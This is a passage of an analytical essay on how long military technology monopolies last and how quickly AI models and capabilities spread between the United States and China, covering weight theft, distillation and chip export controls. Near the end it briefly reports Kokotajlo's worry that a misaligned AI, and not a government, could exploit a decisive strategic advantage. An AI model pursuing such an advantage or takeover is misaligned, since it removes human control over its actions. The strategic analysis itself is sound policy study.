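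Horowitz expects nuclear weapons to become cheaper as knowledge spreads and more scientists gain experience, which helps explain later adopters such as Pakistan. North Korea is harder to explain, and the reviewer cites it as proof that a poor state can get a weapon it badly wants. Horowitz did not design his theory to explain what states want, so it cannot by itself predict which states will try to acquire a weapon.

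The Gillis' theory fits the long delays in turbofans, submarines and stealth. But it explains less of the delay in submarines and stealth than it seems to, because part of each delay passed before the rival made a serious effort. The atomic bomb also became easier to make as its technology matured. The Gillis accept that this happens with old technology, and limit their claim to the most advanced weapons of each period. But a rival may not need the most advanced version, since even a crude nuclear bomb can destroy a city.

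Ding and Dafoe's theory covers few of the seven cases because most of them are single weapons. It best fits the Soviet Union's failure to build the strike network its own officers had described, since the country lacked a civilian computer industry to draw on. Cheap drones built from commercial parts are harder for it to explain because they reached armies and armed groups within a few years, much faster than electricity did. Ding and Dafoe could reply that a drone is only one application of computing, and that a military transformed by computing would need many more. That is consistent with their theory, but it implies that a single application can spread quickly and shift the balance on a battlefield long before the transformation is complete.

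## How long the monopolies lasted and whether they are getting shorter

The seven cases cover ten monopolies, because jets, nuclear weapons and precision weapons each include two. The median service gap for the ten is 12 years.

The figures below are in years, and a plus sign marks a minimum. Where a case had several possible figures, the table uses one and the others are tested in the text.

| Monopoly | Test gap | Service gap | Parity gap | Countermeasure gap |
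|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek fire | 430+ | 430+ | 430+ | Unknown |
| All-big-gun battleship | 3 | 2.8 | 12+ | 4+ |
| First jet fighters | 1.8 | Under 1 | 5 | Under 1 |
| Atomic bomb | 4.1 | 6+ | 25 | 81+ |
| Thermonuclear bomb | 3 | 1.5+ | 16 | Not started |
| Quiet submarines | 18 | 17 | 30+ | 30+ |
| Guided bombs | 7 | 7 | 55 | 24 |
| Stealth aircraft | 33 | 34 | 43+ | 37+ |
| Precision-strike networks | 32 | 22 | 25+ | 25+ |
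| Modern turbofans | 33 | About 21 | 21+ | Not applicable |
| **Median** | **12.5** | **12** | **About 55** | **At least 25** |

The average service gap would be about 54 years with Greek fire and 12 without it, so a single medieval weapon accounts for most of the average. The median is less sensitive to one extreme case, but it still depends heavily on which monopolies are included, because it falls between 7 and 17 years and no monopoly on the list had a service gap in that range. Leaving out any one of the five longest monopolies lowers the median to 7 years, and leaving out any one of the five shortest raises it to 17.

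Changing the definitions matters less. Where a case has more than one possible figure, using the shorter one, such as 12 years for stealth fighters alone, gives a median service gap of 9.5 years, and using the longer one gives 14. Seven of the ten monopolies lasted more than five years, five lasted more than ten, and four lasted about twenty or more.

### Counting monopolies that have not ended

Only four of the ten parity gaps have a known end. The median of those four is about 20 years, which is too low because it leaves out the six censored cases. The standard remedy is a survival curve, which shows the share of monopolies still running after a given time. Statisticians usually draw it with the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each censored case until its last observation and then drops it.

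| Parity reached after | Cases still under observation | Share that survives this step | Share still running afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years (first jets) | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 16 years (thermonuclear bomb) | 8 | 7/8 | 79% |
| 25 years (atomic bomb) | 6 | 5/6 | 66% |
| 55 years (guided bombs) | 2 | 1/2 | 33% |

Each figure in the last column is the one above it multiplied by the new fraction. Only eight cases remain at 16 years because the jet monopoly had already ended and the battleship's record stops at 12 years. The median is 55 years, where the curve first falls below one half.

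That estimate depends on very little evidence, since only guided bombs and Greek fire were still under observation after 55 years. If Russia's converted glide bombs do not count as comparable to American ones, the curve never falls below 66 percent and there is no median. The method also assumes the cases that dropped out would have continued much like the others. This is doubtful for submarines, whose record stops because the Soviet Union collapsed, partly under the cost of competing.

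Countermeasure gaps are even harder to summarize because only two of the seven with figures have ended, those for the first jets and for satellite-guided bombs. At least four of the seven have lasted 25 years or more, but the data give no upper limit on how long such gaps last.

### Bostrom's superpower races

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared when the United States and the Soviet Union acquired six technologies. His table also covers other countries, so it can be used to calculate the wait for a third country as well.

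| Technology | First country | Gap to the other superpower | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | 49 months | Britain, 7 years after the first |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | 36 months | Britain, 5 years |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | 4 months | France, 8 years |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | 1 month | China, 42 years |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | 4 months | Britain, 9 years, with bought American missiles |
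| Multiple warheads on one missile, each with its own target | United States, 1970 | 60 months | Britain, 9 years |

The mean gap between the superpowers is about 26 months and the median is 20. Bostrom warns that such gaps are somewhat arbitrary because they depend on what counts as an equivalent capability. If the Soviet layered device of 1953 counts as a fusion bomb, the fusion bomb gap shrinks to 9 months and the median of all six gaps drops to 6.5. The one-month gap in human spaceflight is measured from Yuri Gagarin's orbit to a 15-minute American flight that did not reach orbit. An American first orbited the earth ten months after Gagarin.

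The choice of milestone can also change which country came first. Bostrom dates the intercontinental missile by deployment, which puts the United States first. But the Soviet Union successfully flew one in August 1957, about 15 months before an American missile covered its full range.

Satellites and human spaceflight were not weapons, although the rockets had military uses. When Katja Grace asked her reading group how useful these comparisons were, one reader likened space projects to a peacock's tail and thought bombs were the better guide. Excluding the two space races raises the mean to 37 months and the median to 42.5.

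Even the four weapons came out of races between two prepared rivals. Both superpowers had large rocket programmes by the mid-1950s, and both announced plans for a satellite in 1955. The follower's programme was already under way at the first launch, so the gap measures how far apart the two projects finished, not how long it takes to copy a weapon from scratch. The third country arrived a median of 8.5 years after the first, which gives some idea of how much longer copying from scratch takes, though part of that delay reflects a lack of interest or money.

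The number of contenders also affects the gap. If each contender's finishing date follows the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of three years, the expected gap between the first two to finish is 3.4 years with two contenders, 1.6 with ten and 1.1 with a hundred. Bostrom points out that the gap shrinks only slowly as more contenders join, and that few strategic technologies attract more than a handful of serious ones.

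### Silk, porcelain and two centuries of machines

Bostrom also suggests that the gaps between technology leaders and their nearest followers have narrowed over the long run. His oldest example is silk, which China may have begun producing around 3000 BC. China made it a capital crime to reveal the technique or export silkworms. According to a traditional story, a Japanese expedition captured silkworm eggs and four Chinese girls who knew the craft around AD 300, though Bostrom doubts the story would withstand historical scrutiny. The Byzantine Empire began producing silk in the sixth century. Counting from 3000 BC to the Japanese expedition, the monopoly lasted about 3,300 years. Genetic studies suggest that people domesticated the silkworm later, which would shorten the monopoly to about 2,400 years.

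Porcelain took about 1,100 years to pass from Tang China to European makers, who mastered it in the eighteenth century. Korean and Japanese potters had made it earlier, so the figure applies only to Europe. Porcelain and the previous example are both famous because they lasted so long, and neither product posed a military threat to nearby rivals. Comparing them with the atomic bomb therefore exaggerates the trend toward shorter monopolies.

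Economists have measured the spread of civilian technology more systematically. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003. For most countries there is no record of when a technology arrived, so they inferred the date from how its use grew. Use typically rises steeply soon after arrival and then levels off. For steam and motor ships, this method gives arrival dates of 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

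The method produced plausible and precise dates for 836 of 1,278 country-technology pairs. Countries adopted a technology an average of 47 years after its invention, with a median of 35. The journal version, Comin and Hobijn (2010), gives an average of 45. The lag was 4.3 years shorter on average for a technology invented ten years later. This trend was about the same before and after 1950, so the acceleration began long before computers or post-war globalization.

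Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, measured how quickly countries' levels of technology use converge. The gap between countries typically closed by 4 percent a year, a rate that halves it in about 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries. They found an average lag of 41 years. The lag was about 1.1 percent shorter for each year later that a technology was invented, a fall of two thirds over a century. The last column below gives the time between a country that adopted early and one that adopted late, based on the 10th and 90th percentiles of their estimates.

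| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag | Early to late country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spinning | 1779 | 117 years | 136 years |
| Steel, nineteenth-century process | 1855 | 66 years | 93 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years | 91 years |
| Steel, oxygen process | 1950 | 14 years | 17 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years | 26 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years | 2 years |
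| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years | 5 years |

Electric cars show why an adoption lag does not measure the length of a monopoly. Their lag is counted from a 1973 General Motors prototype, but for decades few people anywhere wanted to buy an electric car. When the cars became practical, 21 countries adopted them at almost the same time. The average lag is 37 years, but no country kept the technology to itself for that long.

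The time a technology takes to spread worldwide can overstate how long a monopoly lasted, because a rival with skilled workers and a market may acquire it much sooner. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) recounts how Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. Samuel Slater, a former mill apprentice, was running English-style spinning machines in Rhode Island by 1790, about two decades after their invention. The average country took more than a century to adopt mechanical spinning.

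The newest technologies also seem to spread faster than they do. The data end in 2023, so the longest lag they can record for 4G is 14 years, and Fink and colleagues had usable estimates for only 32 countries. Oxygen steelmaking is better evidence of acceleration because long lags had half a century to appear in the data. It also uses heavy industrial equipment, so faster diffusion is not limited to phones and software. But its makers wanted to sell it, and the holder of a secret weapon usually does not want to sell.

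In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), Fink and colleagues distinguish when a technology reaches a country from how intensively the country uses it. They found that, for technologies invented before 1990, arrival lags in rich and poor countries converged while intensity of use diverged. This distinction resembles the one between the service gap and the parity gap. A rival may field its first squadron sooner than in the past without reaching comparable strength any sooner.

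### Military technology before industry

Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, studied only military technology, over a much longer period. They followed 373 states and smaller societies in 35 regions from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. For each century they recorded which of 46 items a society used, including metals, projectiles, armour, war animals and fortifications, and combined these records into a score. They then tested which conditions in one century predicted the score in the next.

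World population, the spread of iron and cavalry, and having a language related to that of a well-armed society all predicted more advanced military technology. So did closeness to the Silk Road trade routes. Arabia, for example, adopted many of the weapons used across Eurasia around AD 300, as trade drew it closer to the Roman and Persian empires. A state's population, territory, and sophistication of government had no detectable effect.

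These results support the idea that better connections spread weapons, but they are weaker evidence that diffusion kept speeding up. The leading regions advanced at a fairly steady pace after about 3000 BC, while latecomers advanced faster until they caught up. Because the study uses 100-year steps, it cannot detect a monopoly that lasted 20 years. It also does not separate invention from adoption or conquest.

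### Why the modern military cases run the other way

If anything, monopolies became longer during the twentieth century. The four monopolies that began between 1906 and 1954 had service gaps of roughly six years or less, while the five that began between 1961 and 2005 had gaps of 7 to 34 years. When Krepinevich (1994) warned in *Cavalry to Computer*, after the Gulf War, that long-term American military dominance was "not preordained", the stealth monopoly would last another 23 years.

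This comparison has serious weaknesses. The early followers, Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union, all made great efforts to catch up, whereas after 1991 Russia was short of money and China started from far behind. The recent sample also leaves out weapons that spread at once, such as cheap drones, because they never gave anyone a monopoly. Nine cases chosen for their fame cannot establish a trend, but they do refute the claim that every kind of military monopoly has become shorter.

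Ideas may now travel faster than they once did, while complex hardware does not. The modern cases fit the claim about hardware, in line with the Gillis' argument about complexity. Soviet analysts knew of the American stealth programme two years before the first prototype flew, and Soviet officers could describe a strike network that their industry could not build. But ideas already travelled quickly in the first half of the twentieth century. Naval thinkers in three countries proposed the all-big-gun battleship within about a year of one another, and physicists published the discovery of fission in 1939.

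Slow copying of a difficult product is not new either. Europeans handled Chinese porcelain for centuries before they could make it. Oxygen steelmaking was complicated but spread quickly, because suppliers would sell the equipment and teach buyers to use it. Most of the slow cases therefore seem to involve both a product that is hard to make and a holder that refuses to help, though China was slow to copy the Spey engine even with British help.

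The value of a year's lead has changed as well. In an essay about AI, Kokotajlo argues that at several points in the past 300 years the strongest state could have defeated the entire world as it was 30 years earlier. A lead matters more when technology changes quickly. American fighters went from propellers to supersonic flight in about ten years after 1944, so a rival 12 years behind would have been helpless. But the F-22, which entered service in 2005, is still one of the best fighters in the world. China's J-20 came 12 years later, and that delay probably hurt China less than the same delay would have hurt the Soviet Union in the 1950s.

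### Base rates for particular situations

Adoption lags vary more with the technology than with the country. In the data of Fink and colleagues, taken separately, differences between technologies account for 58 percent of the variation in lags and differences between countries account for 28 percent. A planner should therefore consider which technology the rival lacks before using the overall median of 12 years.

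One useful question is whether the rival was already working on the weapon when the leader put it into service.

| Rival's position | Monopolies | Service gaps in years |
|---|---|---|
| Already working on it | 5: first jets, thermonuclear bomb, battleship, atomic bomb, turbofans | Under 1, 1.5+, 2.8, 6+, about 21 |
| No serious programme | 2: quiet submarines, stealth aircraft | 17, 34 |
| Unclear | 3: guided bombs, networks, Greek fire | 7, 22, 430+ |

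When a rival was already working on the technology, the median monopoly lasted 2.8 years. Adding the four of Bostrom's races that are not on the list lowers the median to about a year and a half, though some of his dates are for tests and others for deployments. The Soviet atomic programme was small until Hiroshima, but removing it from the group barely changes the result.

Turbofans are the exception. China had been developing the WS-15 since the 1990s, before the F-22 entered service, but still needed about two decades after the F-22's entry. An early start helps much less if the rival cannot make the parts, so the rival's main obstacle matters as well as its starting date.

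| Main obstacle for the rival | Monopolies | Service gaps in years |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the time to build | 2: first jets, battleship | Under 1, 2.8 |
| An idea | 1: thermonuclear bomb | 1.5+ |
| A material | 1: atomic bomb | 6+ |
| A production skill | 5: guided bombs, submarines, turbofans, stealth aircraft, Greek fire | 7, 17, about 21, 34, 430+ |
| An organization | 1: precision-strike networks | 22 |

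Bostrom gives public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, as another example of a monopoly that depended on an idea. British government cryptographers secretly discovered the main methods in the early 1970s, and academics independently found and announced them within a few years. Silk is another case in which rivals lacked a material, since nobody could produce it without silkworms. That monopoly lasted thousands of years, so the atomic bomb's six years should not serve as a general rule for materials.

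The evidence that organizational obstacles cause delays comes from only one case, the Soviet Union, which also lacked electronics. *Double or Nothing?* (2020) gives a reason to expect such delays. After a state manages to "buy, beg, steal or copy" an invention, it faces further hurdles in using it to transform its forces.

Production skill is the only obstacle with more than two cases, and the median of its five cases is about 21 years. Even if those cases were a random sample, the 94 percent confidence interval for the true median would run from the shortest gap to the longest, or from 7 years to more than 430. For rivals already at work, the corresponding interval runs from a few months to about 21 years. The labels in both tables are also judgements made after seeing how long each monopoly lasted, which makes the groups look more distinct than they would have in advance.

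## AI models as copyable software

In most of the longest-lasting monopolies, rivals lacked a production skill, such as casting turbine blades. Copying a trained AI model requires no such skill. The model consists of weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts, and a copy of those numbers works exactly as well as the original. But a state that obtains a copy still needs chips to run the model and armed forces that know how to use it.

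### Weights and ideas

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about two and a quarter hours. A server with eight modern AI chips has enough memory to run one copy. A thief gets only the current version, however, so the leader is ahead again when it finishes the next one.

In March 2023 someone leaked LLaMA, a model that the American company Meta had shared with researchers. Within weeks, outside programmers had made versions that followed instructions, needed less memory or handled images. Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain, recounts this in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute. By comparison, Soviet engineers needed 34 months to fly a copy of the B-29 bomber.

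Published ideas take a little longer to spread, because someone has to turn them into a working model. Dotterrer calls their spread "idea fluidity". He points out that the physics of the atomic bomb also spread completely, but fissile material did not. By contrast, AI researchers publish their methods, and anyone can buy the hardware unless a government forbids the sale. But he overstates how open the leading American labs are. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method.

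### Two earlier secrets made of software

Public-key cryptography began as a British government secret. James Ellis, who worked for the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that it was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. It relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is very hard. In 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently found essentially the same method, without any leak, and published it. The monopoly had lasted about three and a half years.

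GCHQ gained little from its head start. Computers of the time were slow, the agency did not put the method into wide use, and it acknowledged the discovery only in 1997. Measured by the intervals used for weapons, GCHQ had a test gap but hardly any service gap.

EternalBlue was a ready-to-use cyberweapon that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote to break into computers through a flaw in how Windows shares files. The NSA reportedly used it for more than five years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April 2017. Others could then use it without a factory and with very little skill. By early May, criminals were using it to install cryptocurrency-mining software on other people's machines. On 12 May, the WannaCry attack, which the US government later blamed on North Korea, used it to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

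Microsoft had released a fix a month before the leak, and it was as easy to copy as the weapon, but the victims had not installed it. AI makes this delay more dangerous, because an attacker can use it to study a fix and find the flaw it repairs. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes a test in which the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes had reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000.

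A stolen model lies between these two cases. Like EternalBlue, it works immediately, but how much its new owner can do with it depends on how many chips they have.

### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates of the lag concern open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as a given open-weight model, on a combined index of tests, to when the open-weight model's weights became public. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the count continues until a better open-weight model appears. The estimate therefore depends partly on when in the release cycle it is made.

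Other researchers have used other tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of them private so that developers cannot train their models on the questions. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), bases its estimates on tests in which models attack simulated computer networks.

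| Measure | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Combined test scores, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Epoch's general capability index, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task completed, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Attacks on simulated networks, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Epoch's cybersecurity index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
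| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The difference between public and private benchmarks suggests that public scores overstate how well the followers' models perform. The lag in cybersecurity matters most for military use, and it is longer than the general lag. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cybersecurity index in October, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

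AISI found in December that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June. Neither model could complete the institute's hardest exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two newest flagship models could. In every completed run, they broke into a network with no deliberately planted weakness, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. A model that is a few months behind can therefore fail consistently at a task that the newest models complete reliably.

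The open-weight lag is also an imperfect measure of the gap between the United States and China. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was six months behind by Raschka's measure, further behind than Kimi. The Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October, before it published the weights. A closed American model had reached the same score on 1 September, so Moonshot was one to two months behind.

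All of these lags are very short compared with those in the earlier cases. Among the ten monopolies in those cases, the shortest test gap was 21 months, for the first jets. But benchmark scores do not show when either country's armed forces began to use the models, so they cannot establish a service gap.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Developers test a model before they release it, and some use it themselves or show it to partners first. Mantell and Stewart report that Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and released it to the public on 13 October. In November, Anthropic published new cryptography results that an internal model had found.

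The true lag between two labs is the lag between their public releases, plus the time the leader holds its model back, minus the time the follower does. If an American lab keeps a model private for four months and a Chinese lab for one, a public lag of three months means a true lag of six. Outsiders rarely know how long either lab waited. The leader probably has more reason to wait, because a follower needs publicity and has less to lose from being copied. The public lag therefore tends to understate the leader's advantage.

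The safeguards on public models have a similar effect. AISI tested the two OpenAI models with their cybersecurity safeguards turned off, so the results show what OpenAI's staff or a government partner could do with them. The public gets a more limited version.

### The dispute over distillation

A company can also copy some of a model's ability without having its weights. In distillation, engineers send a stronger model many questions, record its answers and, if possible, its reasoning, and train their own model to imitate them. To the stronger model's owner, the questions look like ordinary customer use.

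In a joint advisory in September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The advisory describes resellers called "transfer stations" that hid where requests came from, and premium subscriptions that teams of developers shared. The agencies accept that distillation is legitimate in itself, but they object to evading geographic restrictions and breaking the American companies' terms of use. They call the practice the core of the Chinese companies' strategy.

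Distillation is common in China. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents. Reuters' earlier *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found that researchers had trained defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

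How much distillation contributes is much less certain. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. The agencies say that DeepSeek used distillation to train its R1 model, released in January 2025. Dotterrer credits the same model to techniques from Western research, which DeepSeek recombined with few chips. Both accounts can be true. The agencies refer to billions of distilled tokens (the word fragments that models process), whereas a large model trains on trillions. Distilled text is therefore a tiny share of the training data by volume, but worked examples of good reasoning are far more useful than an average web page. Nobody has published an estimate of how many months distillation saves.

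A company that relied on distillation alone would always stay behind the original developer, because engineers cannot distil a model until they can use it, and training then takes time. Theft of the weights does not have this limit. A company with its own researchers, however, could use distillation to catch up and then continue independently.

### Chips as the remaining barrier

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If both countries had the same model weights, the United States could run about seven copies for every Chinese one. It could also try more experiments and train larger models, which is the main argument that chips preserve its lead.

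American export controls try to preserve this advantage. The controls had covered shipments of hardware but not its remote use, so Chinese companies got around them by renting chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this. In announcing it, the US Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS 2026) said that remote computing should not circumvent existing restrictions.

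Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

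The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 15,800 units, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. A Chinese company can still run a model for many users on 760 H100s, but leading developers train on clusters more than a hundred times as large.

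The same rule removed the export classification for model weights that the previous administration had introduced in January 2025. The government had already stopped enforcing the regulations that included this classification. American policy now focuses on the part of AI that is hardest to copy.

There is some evidence that the new controls will hurt. In November The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas chips. That would be a large delay for a company one to two months behind, although Moonshot has an interest in making the controls look harmful.

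Better algorithms help followers catch up. Dotterrer writes that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a country with a seventh of the leader's computing power could repeat the leader's best training run after about 21 months (ln 7 ÷ ln 3 = 1.8 years). China's actual lag is far shorter. Chinese companies have concentrated their chips on a few models, rented others abroad and learned from the outputs of American models, so a ratio of national totals exaggerates their handicap. Reuters adds that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, could undercut the chip controls because it lets a developer obtain abilities that would otherwise require more computing power.

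Export controls also last only as long as the policy behind them. In December 2025 the White House allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. At the time, according to Dotterrer, 18 of the world's 20 largest clusters mainly used chips of that generation.

### Fast models and slow armies

Horowitz's 2018 article on AI and the balance of power sketches two futures using adoption-capacity theory, which ties an innovation's spread to its cost and the reorganization it requires. In one, military AI depends on commercial technology. Companies in many countries copy one another, any lead is brief, and armed forces with similar software compete through the number of weapons they have and how they use them. In the other, the most important applications have no civilian counterpart. An algorithm that manages a battle at machine speed, for example, has to resist hacking and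 work with classified equipment. A rival would have to steal or reinvent it, so the first country to succeed would keep its advantage longer.

Both scenarios have partly come true. General-purpose models come from commercial companies and spread within months, and Chinese military researchers build on American models. But training is so expensive that only a few American and Chinese firms have the best models. Horowitz thought that companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore might become leaders or fast followers, unless computing power became too expensive for most countries. His warning about cost has proved more accurate. Little is public about military systems with no civilian counterpart, so it is too early to say how quickly they spread.

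Dotterrer concludes that the country that puts new models into service fastest will have the advantage. Suppose one country builds a model three months before its rival gets an equivalent. If the first country's armed forces need twelve months to adapt the model and the rival's need three, the rival puts its model into service six months earlier, and the service gap is negative.

The Pentagon has told its departments to integrate commercial models within thirty days of their release. Dotterrer doubts that the departments can do this. Ships, aircraft and forward bases often cannot reach a data centre, so a model has to run on small local computers, and engineers must adapt every new version. The US Army trains officers for this work but promotes them less often than their peers, and companies offer much higher pay. China, by contrast, has built institutions to move civilian technology into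 military use.

He supports his claims about American obstacles better than his claims about Chinese performance. He describes how China's system is supposed to work but gives no example in which its armed forces fielded a model sooner. The Soviet Union's experience with strike networks is a reason not to judge a military by its plans. Still, his main point fits the history of precision weapons, in which the bombs spread in about seven years but the networks to direct them took more than twenty.

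### Could a few months be enough?

Kokotajlo argues in a 2019 essay that short lags don't rule out a decisive strategic advantage. He starts from a prediction he attributes to Paul Christiano, that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. If so, a one-year lead would be equivalent to a lead of 10 to 100 years during the Industrial Revolution.

| Lead | If progress is 10 times faster | 60 times faster | 100 times faster |
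|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 15 years | 25 years |
| 6 months | 5 years | 30 years | 50 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 60 years | 100 years |
| 3 years | 30 years | 180 years | 300 years |

Kokotajlo believes that a 30-year lead at the old pace of progress would have been enough to conquer the world. By that standard, a six-month lead is enough only if progress is at least 60 times faster, and a three-month lead is not enough at any speed-up in his range. He also equates six months with 15 to 150 years, though, which would require a speed-up of 30 to 300 times. He thinks there is at least a 30 percent chance that a single project could gain such an advantage. He worries mainly that an AI the leading project had failed to align with human interests, rather than a government, would use it.

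Kokotajlo also answers the objection that no project can out-research the rest of the world. Suppose the world publishes 100 discoveries a month, while the leading project secretly makes 12 more and the second project secretly makes 10. Both can use everything public, so the leader's advantage grows by two discoveries every month. To stay ahead, the leader only has to be better at research than each rival individually and equally good at keeping secrets. If the other projects pooled their discoveries, they would overtake it. He thinks such a coalition would be hard to organize, because much AI progress comes from a few talented people talking face to face.

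The arithmetic depends on everything speeding up together. Suppose a new weapon takes ten years to develop and deploy, four of them for research and six for building factories, producing the weapon and training crews. If AI makes the research 100 times faster and changes nothing else, the total is still just over six years, or about 1.7 times faster. A lead of six months is then worth about ten months at the old pace. Kokotajlo can reply that his premise was a faster economy and not just faster research, and that robots might build the factories. But his argument then depends mostly on that premise. Cyberattacks are an exception because they need no factory, so a lead in models could matter almost at once.

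Leaks are a second weakness. Kokotajlo expects them to be only slightly more frequent than today, because people will still work in ordinary companies and governments. That would favour a fast-moving leader. If serious leaks happen at random, once every two years on average, a project has a 22 percent chance of keeping its secrets for three years. If progress is 100 times faster, it needs to keep them for only 0.3 years, and its chance of doing so is 86 percent. But if AI systems that are good at hacking make leaks ten times as frequent, the chance of keeping secrets for 0.3 years also drops to 22 percent.

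The Soviet atomic bomb is weak evidence that a monopoly on an AI model would last for years after a theft. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still tested its first bomb four years after the United States did, but most of that time went into producing plutonium. A spy who steals a model's weights takes the finished product, and the thief's country needs only the chips to run it.

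Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle for the leader. Kokotajlo argues that Germany in 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910, but nobody in 1910 could have destroyed German cities in an afternoon. A state that wants to dominate a nuclear power has to find nearly all of its submarines and mobile missiles or shoot down what they launch. Better software might help with the search, but the sensors and interceptors would still take years to build, and the leader would have to trust a system it could never fully test. Unless factories speed up too, a lead of a few months seems more likely to bring an advantage in espionage and cyberattacks than world domination.

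### Withholding models and discoveries

Some developers now keep their models' most dangerous abilities from the public. Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions in November 2026. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for the other version, Claude Mythos 5.2. This lets defenders look for flaws in their own systems with a better tool than most attackers have.

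This head start lasts until someone publishes comparable weights. AISI points out that users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and that nobody can recall it. The institute treats the lag, which it estimates at four to seven months, as advance notice of when such abilities will become available without safeguards. That is long enough to fix a browser, but many hospital computers still lacked Microsoft's fix for EternalBlue two months after its release.

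The discoveries AI models make are harder to contain than the models themselves. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had told the US government about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping others develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the NSA asked both companies to pause this research, but they did not announce a pause in the statement. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

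The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. The history of public-key cryptography supports her view, since a few academics independently found what GCHQ was hiding, without AI. A rival whose models are a few months behind might find the same weaknesses soon after its models are capable enough, and it would have no reason to announce them. Secrecy still gives governments and companies time to replace vulnerable systems, but that work usually takes years.
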